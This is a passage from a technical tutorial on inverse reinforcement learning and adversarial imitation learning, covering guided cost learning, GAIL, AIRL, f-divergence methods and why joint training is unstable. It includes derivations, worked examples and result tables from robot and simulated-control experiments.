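Since log Z does not depend on q, minimising the divergence means finding a policy with low average cost and high entropy. Joint training has to solve this control problem anyway. The biased sampler has an average cost of 0.110 and an entropy of 0.358, so its cost minus entropy is −0.248. The lowest possible value is −log Z ≈ −0.408, and the difference of 0.160 is the divergence. Any reduction in the policy's cost minus entropy therefore reduces the sampler's divergence from the ideal one by the same amount.

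However, this divergence averages over the sampler's trajectories, while the one in Chatterjee and Diaconis's result averages over the target's. Suppose two routes around a table have equal cost and the policy always takes the left one. The divergence that the policy minimises is then log 2 ≈ 0.69, but the one that determines how many samples are needed is infinite. Finn, Christiano and colleagues warn that the estimate can have very high variance when the sampler misses low-cost trajectories. They therefore add the demonstrations to the samples, since the expert's trajectories should have low cost once learning has made progress. The demonstrations cover the right-hand route only if the expert took it.

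### One round on the robot

Finn and colleagues organise training around the policy:

1. Start with a controller, either a random one or one fitted to the demonstrations.
2. Run the controller a few times (five in the simulated tests) and record the trajectories.
3. Add them to a store of all the samples so far.
4. Update the cost network, using the store and the demonstrations.
5. Update the controller under the new cost, using only the newest trajectories.
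6. Go back to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, return both the cost and the controller.

This reverses the nesting of the two loops. Each round of policy learning now includes a cost update, so learning the cost requires no additional robot time.

For step 5, Finn and colleagues used a method that Levine and Abbeel published in 2014. The controller is *linear-Gaussian*, meaning that the command at each moment is a linear function of the state plus Gaussian noise, with separate coefficients for each of the 100 time steps in a five-second movement. The method fits a linear model of the dynamics to the latest trajectories, also separately for each time step. Five trajectories are very little data for this, so it starts from a rough model fitted to all past data. The linear-quadratic regulator, a standard calculation that works backwards from the end of the movement, then gives the new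 controller. A small change to this calculation adds the entropy term.

The linear model is accurate only near the trajectories it was fitted to, so its predictions would be wrong if the new controller moved the arm elsewhere. The update is therefore confined to a *trust region*, in which the new trajectory distribution diverges from the old one by at most ε. This limit also keeps the policy from adapting too fully to a poor early cost. The algorithm adjusts ε by comparing the predicted improvement with the actual one. When the cost changes between rounds, a policy can seem to get worse just because of that change, so Finn and colleagues measure both improvements with the previous cost, which the policy update had used.

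Step 4 is a loop of its own, which repeats the following for K iterations:

1. Draw a random batch of demonstrations.
2. Draw a random batch of samples from the store, the *background batch*.
3. Add the demonstrations to the background batch.
4. Compute the gradient, with the demonstrations in its first term and the enlarged background batch in its second.
5. Change the network's parameters by a small step.

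The third line looks redundant, but the loss can go to minus infinity without it. Suppose the expert shows A and B equally often and the background batch happens to contain only As. With the biased sampler, the loss on this batch is

(cost of A + cost of B)/2 + log [exp(−cost of A)/0.9] = (cost of B − cost of A)/2 + 0.105

The network can lower this loss without limit by raising the cost of A, although the expert chooses A half the time. Adding the demonstrations to the background batch puts exp(−cost of B) in the logarithm too. The logarithm is then at least minus the mean cost of the demonstrations plus a constant, so the loss has a lower bound. Finn and colleagues report that with small batches the objective frequently became unbounded when they didn't add the demonstrations.

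The enlarged batch mixes trajectories from several sources, and each trajectory needs a value for q. The stored samples come from many past controllers, so the algorithm divides by the average probability that all these controllers give to the trajectory. Averaging also reduces large weights. If half the samples came from the biased sampler and half from the ideal one, the weight of C would be 2.7 instead of 13.5. The probabilities of the demonstrations are unknown, so Finn and colleagues fit a single Gaussian distribution to the demonstrated trajectories and use its probabilities instead.

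Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) note in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* that the part of the method that learns the policy suits the smooth, continuous movements typical of robots. The controller's trajectory distribution is Gaussian, with a single peak, so it cannot cover both routes around the table.

### Testing the weights and the entropy term

To check whether the procedure recovers a known answer, Finn and colleagues took 40 demonstrations from four known distributions, in which a simulated point mass travels to the origin from different starting positions. They then measured the divergence between the learned and true trajectories, summed over 100 time steps. It was 230.66 when they weighted the demonstrations using the true probabilities and 272.71 when they used the fitted Gaussian, so the approximation made little difference here. Finn and colleagues call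 the first figure very close, which seems generous. It averages 2.3 per step, the divergence between two bell curves of equal width whose centres are 2.1 standard deviations apart, although in this task the gap is spread over several dimensions.

The ablations are more informative. Without the entropy term, the learned trajectories had about the right mean but no variance, as expected, because minimising only the cost does not reward variation. Without the importance weights, the mean was again about right but the variance was much too large.

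The likely reason is that the cost counts twice if the samples come from the current policy, with q proportional to exp(−cost), and the learner also weights them by exp(−cost). Learning then stops when exp(−2·cost) matches the expert's distribution, which leaves the policy proportional to the square root of that distribution. If the expert chooses one route four times as often as another, the policy chooses it only twice as often. If the expert's distribution is Gaussian, the policy's distribution has twice the variance.

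Leaving out the whole weight, and not just the division by q, is less harmful. With an ideal sampler all the weights are equal, so a plain average over the samples gives the right gradient. Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, justify this simplification for imperfect samplers as well. They show that if the weights stay within fixed limits, the loss of guided cost learning is never more than

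(mean cost of the demonstrations) − (mean cost of the samples) + terms that do not depend on the current cost

and they minimise this bound instead. Unlike the logarithm of a sum, it splits into one term per demonstration, so the cost can change after each one. The bound can be loose, however. For weights between 1.11 and 13.53, one of the constants is already 1.27, and it grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and the smallest weight.

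Ghanem and colleagues tested the methods on four simulated control tasks. They gave each method one expert trajectory and replaced its usual policy learner with the same sampling-based planner. They measured reward over all of training, scaled so that the expert's score was 1.

| Task | Guided cost learning | Ghanem and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 0.92 | 0.99 |
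| MountainCar (driving out of a valley) | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| HalfCheetah (running) | −0.23 | 0.50 |
| Hopper (hopping on one leg) | 0.69 | 0.80 |

These averages favour methods that learn quickly, and the new method also uses second-order updates, which account for the loss's curvature. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the weights.

### Keeping a flexible cost under control

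A network that reads the raw state can explain a few dozen demonstrations in countless ways. Finn and colleagues restrict it first through the form of the cost:

cost(x, u) = ‖A·y(x) + b‖² + w·‖u‖²

Here x is the state, u is the vector of motor torques, and y(x) is a vector of 20 to 100 features that the network computes. Training adjusts A, b and the network's parameters, while the torque weight w stays fixed. The cost is quadratic in the learned features and is never negative. In the simulated tasks, the networks had two hidden layers of 24 to 52 units, and the whole cost function had about 3,000 to 16,000 parameters.

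At the start of training, the network passes the state through unchanged. A relu sets negative values to zero, so the first layer holds two copies of each input, one with its sign reversed. A tilt of −0.3, for example, becomes 0.3 in the second copy and passes through the relu. The initial cost is therefore a quadratic function of the state, and training changes it only as needed to fit the data. Finn and colleagues found that this initialisation improved generalisation.

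They also add two penalties. The usual penalty on large parameters works poorly for a deep network, they argue, because equal changes to different parameters can have very different effects on the cost. Their penalties act instead on how the cost changes in the course of a trajectory. One asks for a steady rate of change:

Σ over time of [(next cost − current cost) − (current cost − previous cost)]²

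Costs of 10, 8, 6 and 4 incur no penalty, while costs of 10, 8, 3 and 4 incur a penalty of 9 + 36 = 45. The penalty applies to both demonstrations and samples, and it discourages the jagged costs that overfitting produces, which are hard for a policy to minimize.

The other penalty applies only to demonstrations and asks the cost to fall as the task progresses:

Σ over time of [max(0, current cost − previous cost − 1)]²

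Finn and colleagues describe this as encouraging a strict decrease. As printed, the formula penalises only rises of more than 1 per step. It would need a plus sign before the 1 to require a fall. The idea suits tasks that consist of reaching a final state, such as putting a plate in a rack, but it would not suit walking, where a good cost need not fall from one stride to the next.

They tested each penalty by leaving it out, on two simulated tasks with two ways of initialising the sampler. The steady-rate penalty improved the results significantly in all four settings, and without it the arm failed to insert a peg into its hole. The decrease penalty helped in three of the four. The method's success therefore depends partly on an engineer's assumptions about what a sensible cost looks like, though these are much less specific than hand-made features.

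### Pegs, plates and almonds

The simulated tests compared guided cost learning with the relative entropy and path-integral methods on three tasks: steering a point around obstacles, reaching for a target with a three-joint arm, and inserting a peg into a hole 10 cm deep with a seven-joint arm. The peg task was the hardest, with 26 state dimensions and contact between the peg and the table. Its true cost included a logarithm of the distance to the target, so no quadratic function of the state could represent it exactly.

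Finn and colleagues gave the older methods neural costs too, so the comparison is mainly between samplers. Guided cost learning generally handled harder tasks. More samples generally did not help the older methods, because the samples all came from the same distribution. Each result averages four runs from each of four starting conditions.

In the tests on a real robot, Finn and colleagues gave demonstrations by guiding the arm of a PR2, a research robot, by hand. The first task was to put a plate gently into a particular slot of a dish rack. A cost function they had written by hand for this task produced a fast, aggressive movement that cracked a plate. They recorded 20 demonstrations at nine positions along a 43 cm rack and tested a tenth position between them. A trial succeeded if the plate ended up unbroken and in the right slot.

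The second task was to pour almonds from one cup into another. The robot could locate the target cup only through a camera, using visual features that a separate network had learned from 3,000 unlabeled images. There were 30 demonstrations, each with the cup in a different place within a 28 by 13 cm rectangle. The score is the percentage of the 15 almonds that landed in the target cup, averaged over two test positions.

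| Task and cost | Relative entropy method | Guided cost learning: policy from joint training | Guided cost learning: cost re-optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural cost | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural cost | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, affine cost | 0% | 0% | – |

The first two rows compare samplers, since both methods had neural costs. The relative entropy method used 100 sampled trajectories for the plate and 150 for each cup position. Guided cost learning used 90 for the plate, and 75 and 130 for the two cup positions, so its advantage did not come from more data for learning the cost.

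The last row compares costs. The *affine* cost replaces the learned features y(x) with the raw inputs. It is quadratic in those inputs but linear in its coefficients, so it is a linear-feature cost in the sense of the previous section. The robot never succeeded at pouring with it. But its only features were squares and products of raw measurements. An engineer designing features for pouring would have added something like the tilt of the cup when it is above the target, and nobody tested that. The result shows that the network found useful features by itself, but not whether they work better than good hand-made ones.

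The percentages are also rough because there was only one test position for the plate and two for the cup. All three positions lay within or near the range of the demonstrations. Finn and colleagues also tried to learn a cost directly from image pixels, but failed because the problem was too underdetermined. The pouring task instead used visual features that reduced each image to the positions of two points.

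The same method reached 84.7% when the robot ran joint training at the new cup position, so the cost kept changing as the policy practised. It reached 34% when the robot trained a new policy there on a finished cost. Finn and colleagues suggest that by practising at the new position, the learner finds out what distinguishes success from failure there, which it cannot learn from the demonstrations alone. They conclude that on complex tasks the learned cost tends to explain the demonstrations only locally, and that one can still get a working robot by keeping the policy and discarding the cost.

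## How is joint learning related to generative adversarial training?

Guided cost learning alternates between a cost that separates the expert's trajectories from the learner's and a policy that makes them harder to separate. *Generative adversarial networks*, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014 to generate data such as images, work in a similar way. A *generator* turns random noise into samples. A *discriminator* is a classifier that takes a sample and outputs D, the probability that it comes from the real data. Its loss is

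−(average of log D on real data) − (average of log(1 − D) on generated samples)

Training alternates between lowering this loss and changing the generator so that its samples get a higher D. If p and q are the densities of the real and generated data, the best discriminator outputs p/(p + q), so an image three times as common in the real data as among the generated samples gets D = 0.75. When the two distributions are the same, the best output is 0.5 everywhere. In imitation learning, the demonstrations are the real data and the policy is the generator.

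### Building the discriminator out of the cost

A typical generator can produce an image but cannot compute how likely it was to produce that image. A stochastic policy can compute the probability of each of its actions. Finn, Christiano and colleagues used this fact to write q directly into the discriminator, and replaced the unknown p with the maximum entropy model:

D(τ) = [exp(−cost(τ))/Z] / [exp(−cost(τ))/Z + q(τ)]

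The discriminator is still an ordinary classifier. Its last step applies a sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability, to −cost − log Z − log q. Training learns Z along with the parameters of the cost network.

The proof that this is guided cost learning has three parts. The average of exp(−cost(τ))/Z and q(τ), written m(τ), estimates the density of a batch that is half demonstrations and half samples.

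1. Setting the derivative of the discriminator's loss with respect to Z to zero gives Z = average of exp(−cost)/m over the mixed batch. This is the importance-sampling estimate of the partition function, with the demonstrations added to the samples.
2. At this Z, the gradient for the cost network is the mean cost gradient of the demonstrations minus a weighted average of the cost gradient over the mixed batch, with weights [exp(−cost)/Z]/m. Guided cost learning has the same gradient if it uses the same weights.
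3. Let the policy minimise log(1 − D) − log D. The denominators cancel, which leaves cost + log q + log Z. On average, this is the policy's cost minus its entropy, plus log Z, exactly the divergence that the policy minimises in guided cost learning.

The result depends on several assumptions. The policy's density must be computable, which rules out deterministic policies. The proof uses the trajectory form of the maximum entropy model, so it treats the dynamics as deterministic. It also holds the importance weights constant when differentiating the cost, and it estimates the demonstrations' density with the current model.

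The last assumption weakens the equivalence. *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) points out that this assumption biases the gradient. In the example with three trajectories of costs 0, 1 and 2, the biased sampler, which picks A 90% of the time, gives Z ≈ 1.62 instead of 1.503, even with unlimited data. The ideal sampler gives the correct Z, but D is 0.5 everywhere and the gradient is half the true likelihood gradient, because half of the mixed batch consists of demonstrations, which cancel half of the first term. This gradient still points in the right direction, and both gradients are zero once the model matches the expert.

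The best cost in this construction satisfies exp(−cost)/Z = p regardless of the current policy, so in principle, unlike an ordinary discriminator, it remains usable after training ends.

### Matching occupancy measures

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, arrived at adversarial training from a different direction. They asked which policy one would get by first learning a cost and then solving the control problem for it, if the cost could be any function of state and action. Such a flexible cost overfits, so they subtracted a convex penalty ψ(cost) from the objective. They proved that the resulting policy minimises

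−(policy's entropy) + ψ*(learner's occupancy measure − expert's occupancy measure)

where ψ*(x) is the largest value of x·cost − ψ(cost) over all costs. In other words, ψ* measures how much worse than the expert any cost can make the learner look, after subtracting the penalty for that cost. Inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning is therefore a way to match occupancy measures, and the choice of ψ determines how to measure the mismatch.

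A constant penalty on the cost function forces the policy to match the demonstrations exactly. The cost then acts as a Lagrange multiplier that sets how much each mismatch counts, and the nested loop repeatedly adjusts these multipliers. Exact matching is not useful with only a few demonstrations, because it forbids every state-action pair missing from them. At the other extreme, a penalty that is zero for weighted sums of fixed features, with a weight vector of length at most 1, and infinite for all other costs gives Abbeel and Ng's distance between feature expectations.

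Ho and Ermon's own penalty permits any negative cost. It is the expert's average of

−cost − log(1 − exp(cost))

To see what this does, write the cost as log(1 − D), with D between 0 and 1. The penalty becomes the expert's average of −log(1 − D) − log D. The objective for the cost, apart from the entropy term, is the learner's average cost minus the expert's average cost minus the penalty. The expert's log(1 − D) terms cancel, leaving

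(learner's average of log(1 − D)) + (expert's average of log D)

This is the discriminator's loss with the sign reversed, so the best classifier gives the best cost. (Here D is always the probability that a pair comes from the expert, whereas Ho and Ermon use it for the probability that the pair comes from the learner.) The penalty also limits the gain from continually lowering the cost of the expert's behaviour, because log D cannot exceed zero.

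Up to a constant, the maximum of this expression is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, defined here as the sum of the two occupancy measures' Kullback–Leibler divergences from their average. It is zero only when the occupancy measures agree, and it never exceeds 2·log 2 ≈ 1.39. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), which studies imitation in systems with several agents, still presents the method in this form.

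The algorithm, known as GAIL, repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its state-action pairs.
2. Take a gradient step on the discriminator, using these pairs and the expert's.
3. Update the policy with the cost log(1 − D), using trust region policy optimisation (TRPO).

The discriminator is an ordinary network that takes one state-action pair at a time, so it needs neither q nor Z.

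### GAIL's scores, and the cost it loses

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on simulated control tasks with known rewards. Their baselines included behaviour cloning and a feature-matching method that used Abbeel and Ng's linear costs. The feature-matching method had the same kind of policy network as GAIL and the same amount of interaction with the environment. Each demonstration consisted of about 50 state-action pairs. The table shows the smallest dataset for each task.

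| Task (demonstrations) | Behaviour cloning | Linear cost | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (4) | −494 | 734 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Hopper (4) | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Walker (4) | 32 | 3,648 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
| Ant, a four-legged robot (4) | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid (80) | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 | 9,575 |

The linear cost was enough for Hopper and for classic problems such as balancing a pole, but on Ant it led to a policy far worse than random actions, which scored −70. GAIL failed on Reacher, a two-joint arm that moves to a target. With four demonstrations, it scored −67, compared with −43 for random actions and −11 for behaviour cloning.

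GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of practice in the simulator. It took 25 million steps on each of the first four tasks in the table and 75 million on Humanoid. Guided cost learning needs far less practice because it uses a local model of the dynamics, but Ho and Ermon note that it works only if that model is accurate enough.

Some of the scores may also reflect the form of the reward. In Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid, a fall ends the episode. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive, so a policy earns more by staying upright longer, whether or not it resembles the expert. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) found that this bias drives much of the learning on tasks of this kind, unless the algorithm corrects for it.

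The trained discriminator is not usable as a cost because it shows only where the current policy differs from the expert. Suppose the expert's occupancy measure for a state-action pair is 0.03 and the learner's is 0.01. The best discriminator outputs 0.75, and the reward is 1.39. Once the learner also reaches 0.03, the output is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69, although the task has not changed. When every pair matches, every reward is 0.69, so training a new policy on these rewards would not favor any action over another. A positive weight on the policy's entropy would keep the match from being exact, so the discriminator's output would still vary somewhat between pairs, but Ho and Ermon set this weight to zero on every task except Reacher.

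### From whole trajectories to single steps

The discriminator built from the cost avoids this problem in theory, but Finn, Christiano and colleagues did not test it. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did, and found that it performed poorly because a discriminator that judges whole trajectories overfits easily and gives the policy a noisy signal. Fifty demonstrations provide only 50 positive examples for such a classifier, but thousands of state-action pairs. Their method, known as AIRL, therefore applies the same idea to single steps:

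D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / [exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s)]

where π(a|s) is the policy's probability of action a in state s, and f is a learned function. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s). Adding this up over a trajectory gives the total of f plus a bonus for entropy, so f takes the place of the reward in the maximum entropy model.

Suppose the coffee robot is in front of two gaps between chairs. The policy takes the left gap with probability 0.25, and f for this action is −0.5. Then exp(f) = 0.607 and

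D = 0.607/(0.607 + 0.25) = 0.708

reward = log(0.708/0.292) = 0.886 = −0.5 − log 0.25

The discriminator's update raises f with a strength of 1 − D = 0.292 if this pair comes from a demonstration, and lowers it with a strength of D = 0.708 if the pair comes from the learner. The positive reward makes the policy choose the left gap more often. When the probability of that choice reaches 0.607, D is 0.5 and the reward is zero, which is as uninformative as in GAIL. But f remains −0.5, so the network still encodes the preference.

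At the optimum, f equals the logarithm of the expert's action probability. In terms of the soft Q-function, this is Q(s, a) − V(s), called the *advantage* of the action. It already includes everything that the action leads to later under the training dynamics, so it goes out of date if someone moves the chairs. To separate the immediate reward from these consequences, Fu and colleagues split f into two networks, g and h:

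f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γ·h(s′) − h(s)

where s′ is the next state. The terms with h have the form of the shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged, and g is the reward that one keeps. With γ = 0.9, g(s) = 0.9, h(s) = 5 and h(s′) = 4, for example, f is 0.9 + 3.6 − 5 = −0.5, as before. Here the state is worth 0.9 in itself, but the action leads to a state with worse prospects. Under conditions that include deterministic dynamics and a true reward that depends only on the state, g recovers that reward up to a constant. When transfer does not matter, g can also take the action as an input.

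Fu and colleagues compared the methods using 50 demonstrations and TRPO for every policy, and averaged the scores over five runs. These scores are not comparable with Ho and Ermon's because the two papers used different experts.

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator on whole trajectories | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1,358.7 | 140.2 | 1,642.8 |
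| AIRL, reward on state and action | −204.7 | 1,238.6 | 139.1 | 1,839.8 |
| AIRL, reward on state only | −221.5 | 1,089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1,537.9 | 141.1 | 1,811.2 |

On Swimmer, the trajectory version scored about the same as random actions (−11.5). AIRL and GAIL performed about equally, so keeping a separate reward did little harm to imitation. But restricting that reward to depend only on the state halved the score on HalfCheetah.

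The theory behind AIRL is less settled. Fu and colleagues justified it by matching its gradient to the maximum likelihood gradient, but Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, showed that the two agree only after convergence, when the learner already matches the expert. Before then, the best f for a given policy is

log(expert's probability of a in s) + log(expert's visits to s / learner's visits to s)

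The second term changes whenever the policy does, so f is not yet a fixed reward. Arenz and Neumann nevertheless derived the same algorithm another way, by treating the visits in this formula as those of the previous policy. They showed that the policy's objective then gives an upper bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the learner's behaviour from the expert's. With an optimal discriminator, any update that improves this objective, however large, brings the learner closer to the expert.

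### Other divergences

GAIL's Jensen–Shannon divergence is one member of a large family. Any convex function φ with φ(1) = 0 defines a divergence between the expert's occupancy measure p and the learner's q, namely the sum of q·φ(p/q) over all state-action pairs. The literature usually writes f for φ and calls these *f-divergences*. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, turned the family into a general algorithm, f-MAX. It relies on a lower bound that holds for any function T of state and action:

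divergence ≥ (expert's average of T) − (learner's average of φ*(T))

where φ*(t) is the largest value of t·u − φ(u) over u. Training T to raise the right-hand side tightens the bound, and the best T is the derivative of φ at p/q. The policy then treats φ*(T) as its reward. A different φ gives a different method, but T always does the work of a discriminator.

The choice of divergence determines which mistakes count most. In guided cost learning, the policy minimises the *reverse* Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages over the learner's behaviour. The *forward* divergence averages over the expert's behaviour, which in the earlier example is split equally between the two routes around the table.

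| Learner's behaviour | Forward | Reverse | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | infinite | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Left, right or into the table, one third each | 0.41 | infinite | 0.26 |

The forward divergence penalises the missing route much more than the collisions, while the reverse divergence does the opposite. Finn, Christiano and colleagues used this difference to explain why adversarial training can help even when the policy's density is available and one could directly maximise the likelihood of the expert's actions. A policy too simple to represent both routes will spread its probability across the table under maximum likelihood, but will settle on one side under the reverse divergence.

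Each divergence also gives the policy a different reward. With an optimal discriminator, the reward depends only on the ratio of the expert's visits to the learner's:

| Expert's visits / learner's visits | D | Jensen–Shannon (GAIL) | Reverse | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.05 |
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.29 | −1.10 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.39 | 1.10 | −3.30 |

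The entry in the reverse column, log D − log(1 − D), is AIRL's reward. Ghasemipour and colleagues therefore describe AIRL as minimising the reverse divergence, as does *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (2022). Ni and colleagues object that the derivation assumes an ordinary discriminator, whereas AIRL's contains the policy's probability, so f would have to change with the policy for the argument to hold.

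The forward column comes from FAIRL, a variant that Ghasemipour and colleagues use because f-MAX fails for the forward divergence. Its reward seems counterintuitive because it is negative for state-action pairs that the expert visits more often than the learner does. They suggest that the policy first spreads out over the expert's behaviour and then contracts towards it.

Comparing FAIRL with behaviour cloning helps explain why adversarial methods need so few demonstrations. Both minimise a forward divergence, but behaviour cloning compares only action probabilities in the expert's states, while FAIRL also matches the states themselves. With four demonstrations on HalfCheetah, behaviour cloning scored −62, FAIRL scored 7,924 and the method using the reverse divergence scored 8,043. The pattern was similar on three other tasks, so the direction of the divergence mattered much less than matching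 the states. The experts were trained policies without clearly distinct alternatives, such as two routes around a table, so the experiment could not show when the direction matters.

Orsini and colleagues later trained over 500,000 agents with varying settings, and FAIRL did much worse than the other rewards. They suspect the cause is its exponential term, which can produce huge values. AIRL's reward worked best on demonstrations from trained policies, while GAIL's worked best on human demonstrations of opening a door and hammering a nail, possibly because the learner could not reproduce the human data exactly. AIRL's reverse KL divergence can penalise a single unmatched state-action pair without limit, whereas GAIL's Jensen–Shannon divergence is bounded. The result for human demonstrations is tentative because it rests on only two datasets.

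### Using the discriminator only to measure the mismatch

Ni and colleagues' method, f-IRL, keeps the reward in a separate network and uses the discriminator only to estimate D/(1 − D), the ratio of the expert's visits to the learner's. The reward depends on the state alone. In each round, the learner improves its policy under the current reward, retrains the discriminator on the new states, and updates the reward with an exact formula for the gradient of the divergence. For the forward divergence, the formula is

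gradient = −(1/αT) · covariance(total visit ratio of a trajectory, total reward gradient of a trajectory)

where α is the weight on entropy, T is the number of steps, and the covariance is over the learner's trajectories. Gradient descent thus raises the reward of states on trajectories that pass through places the learner visits too rarely. If each trajectory is a single state and α is 1, the formula reduces to the maximum entropy gradient.

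The formula assumes that the policy is already optimal for the current reward, so f-IRL is closer to a nested loop than GAIL is. To save time, Ni and colleagues start each round from the previous policy. They also mix expert trajectories into the covariance, which speeds up learning but biases the gradient until the learner matches the expert.

They tested all the methods with a single demonstration and a discriminator or reward that depended only on the state. The scores are fractions of the expert's return, averaged over three runs.

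| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AIRL | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| f-MAX, reverse divergence | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Maximum entropy, neural reward | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| f-IRL, forward divergence | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

AIRL's collapse contrasts with Fu and colleagues' results. A change of algorithm probably explains much of the difference, because Ni and colleagues replaced TRPO with soft actor-critic, which reuses data from earlier policies. Orsini and colleagues found that putting the policy's probability into the discriminator, as AIRL does, hurts performance, mainly because it works badly with soft actor-critic.

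The plain maximum entropy gradient with a neural reward, which needs no discriminator, did about as well as f-IRL on three of the four tasks. The exception was Ant, where the gap shrank from 0.28 with one demonstration to 0.03 with sixteen.

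## Why does joint training go wrong, and what steadies it?

AIRL's collapse with a different policy learner illustrates how sensitive joint training is. *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (2020) reports that the learning rates of the policy and the discriminator are the most sensitive settings. Choosing them took a random search over 50 configurations, with three runs each, for every algorithm and task. At least five separate mechanisms can destabilize training, and a remedy for one may not fix the others.

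### The reward changes while the policy learns from it

Most current policy learners train a second network, the *critic*, to estimate the future reward of each action. The critic's training target is the reward of the current step plus its own estimate for the next step. In joint training, the discriminator keeps changing the reward, so both parts of the target change rather than only the estimate, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

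Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, worked out how the errors add up:

error in Q(s, a) = expected sum over future steps k of γᵏ · (reward error + critic error at step k)

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a discriminator update that shifts every reward by 0.1 in the same direction changes the discounted return by 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, so the critic's estimates are off by 10 until it adjusts to the new rewards.

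Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, measured how much the reward changes in Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), a relative of GAIL that trains simulated humanoids from motion-capture recordings. AMP's discriminator scores pairs of successive states. The researchers trained a walking policy on 2, 5 or 10 million samples, froze it, and kept training the discriminator. The rewards for the frozen policy's behaviour varied widely, though less when the policy was frozen later. They attribute this variation to the discriminator being trained only on data from the expert and the current learner, which leaves its output arbitrary in other regions. Each policy update can take the learner into those regions.

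The same problem can damage a good starting policy. Orsini and colleagues initialised the policy with behaviour cloning and found that it usually got worse soon afterwards, because an untrained critic and discriminator were updating it. Overall, this initialisation helped very little.

Blondé and colleagues tried rescaling the returns with running statistics, a standard way to handle rewards whose size changes. This helped on no task and significantly hurt performance on Hopper and Walker2d, probably because the statistics still included rewards from outdated discriminators. It is better to store transitions without rewards and compute each reward with the newest discriminator when the transition is used. Another option is to slow the discriminator's learning. In *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026) instead limit each policy update and correct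 the reward to match it.

### A discriminator can be too accurate

Robot states have many dimensions, but a policy usually reaches only a thin region of the state space. If the expert's region and the learner's hardly overlap, a classifier can separate them perfectly, outputting 1 on all expert data and 0 on all learner data. The learner then gets the same reward whatever it does, so if episodes have a fixed length, the expected policy gradient is zero.

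How soon the reward goes flat depends on its form. Suppose the coffee robot has two actions, and the discriminator gives them D = 0.001 and D = 0.002. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is about 0.001 for one and 0.002 for the other, a difference easily lost in noise. With log D, the rewards are −6.91 and −6.21, so the preference is clear. But log D goes to minus infinity as D approaches zero, so small errors in D cause large swings in reward.

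Diwan and colleagues tested how easily AMP's discriminator reaches this point by freezing walking policies after 0.5, 2 and 5 million samples and retraining the discriminator against each. The discriminator reached 100% accuracy within 75 iterations, and its outputs on the learner's motions quickly fell to zero.

This test gives the discriminator an advantage it lacks in normal training, where the policy changes before the discriminator can catch up. Diwan and colleagues suggest that these changing inputs may prevent perfect discrimination, and say it is still unclear why adversarial methods work as well as they do. Their method, NEAR, learns its reward from noisy copies of the expert data before policy training begins, so it has no discriminator. If the discriminator were the main obstacle, NEAR should be clearly better and more repeatable. The table shows the average error in body pose,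 in metres, with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Motion (recorded clips) | NEAR | AMP |
|---|---|---|
| Walking (74) | 0.51 ± 0.15 | 0.51 ± 0.07 |
| Running (26) | 0.62 ± 0.17 | 0.65 ± 0.01 |
| Left punch (19) | 0.37 ± 0.05 | 0.32 ± 0.01 |
| Crane pose (3) | 0.94 ± 0.15 | 0.82 ± 0.09 |
| Mummy walk (1) | 0.66 ± 0.39 | 0.41 ± 0.01 |
| Spin kick (1) | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 0.58 ± 0.10 |

AMP had lower error than NEAR on four of the six motions and varied less between runs on five. NEAR matched the expert's smoothness more closely on four. NEAR also switches between several versions of its reward as the policy improves, and the return often dropped at a switch. This supports the first mechanism, since changing the reward disrupted training even without a discriminator.

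### Rewards that are always positive or always negative

In many tasks, the episode ends early when the robot falls over or finishes the task. Most code counts any later reward as zero. GAIL's reward is always positive, so it encourages the policy to prolong the episode, while a reward that is always negative, such as log D, encourages the policy to end it as soon as possible.

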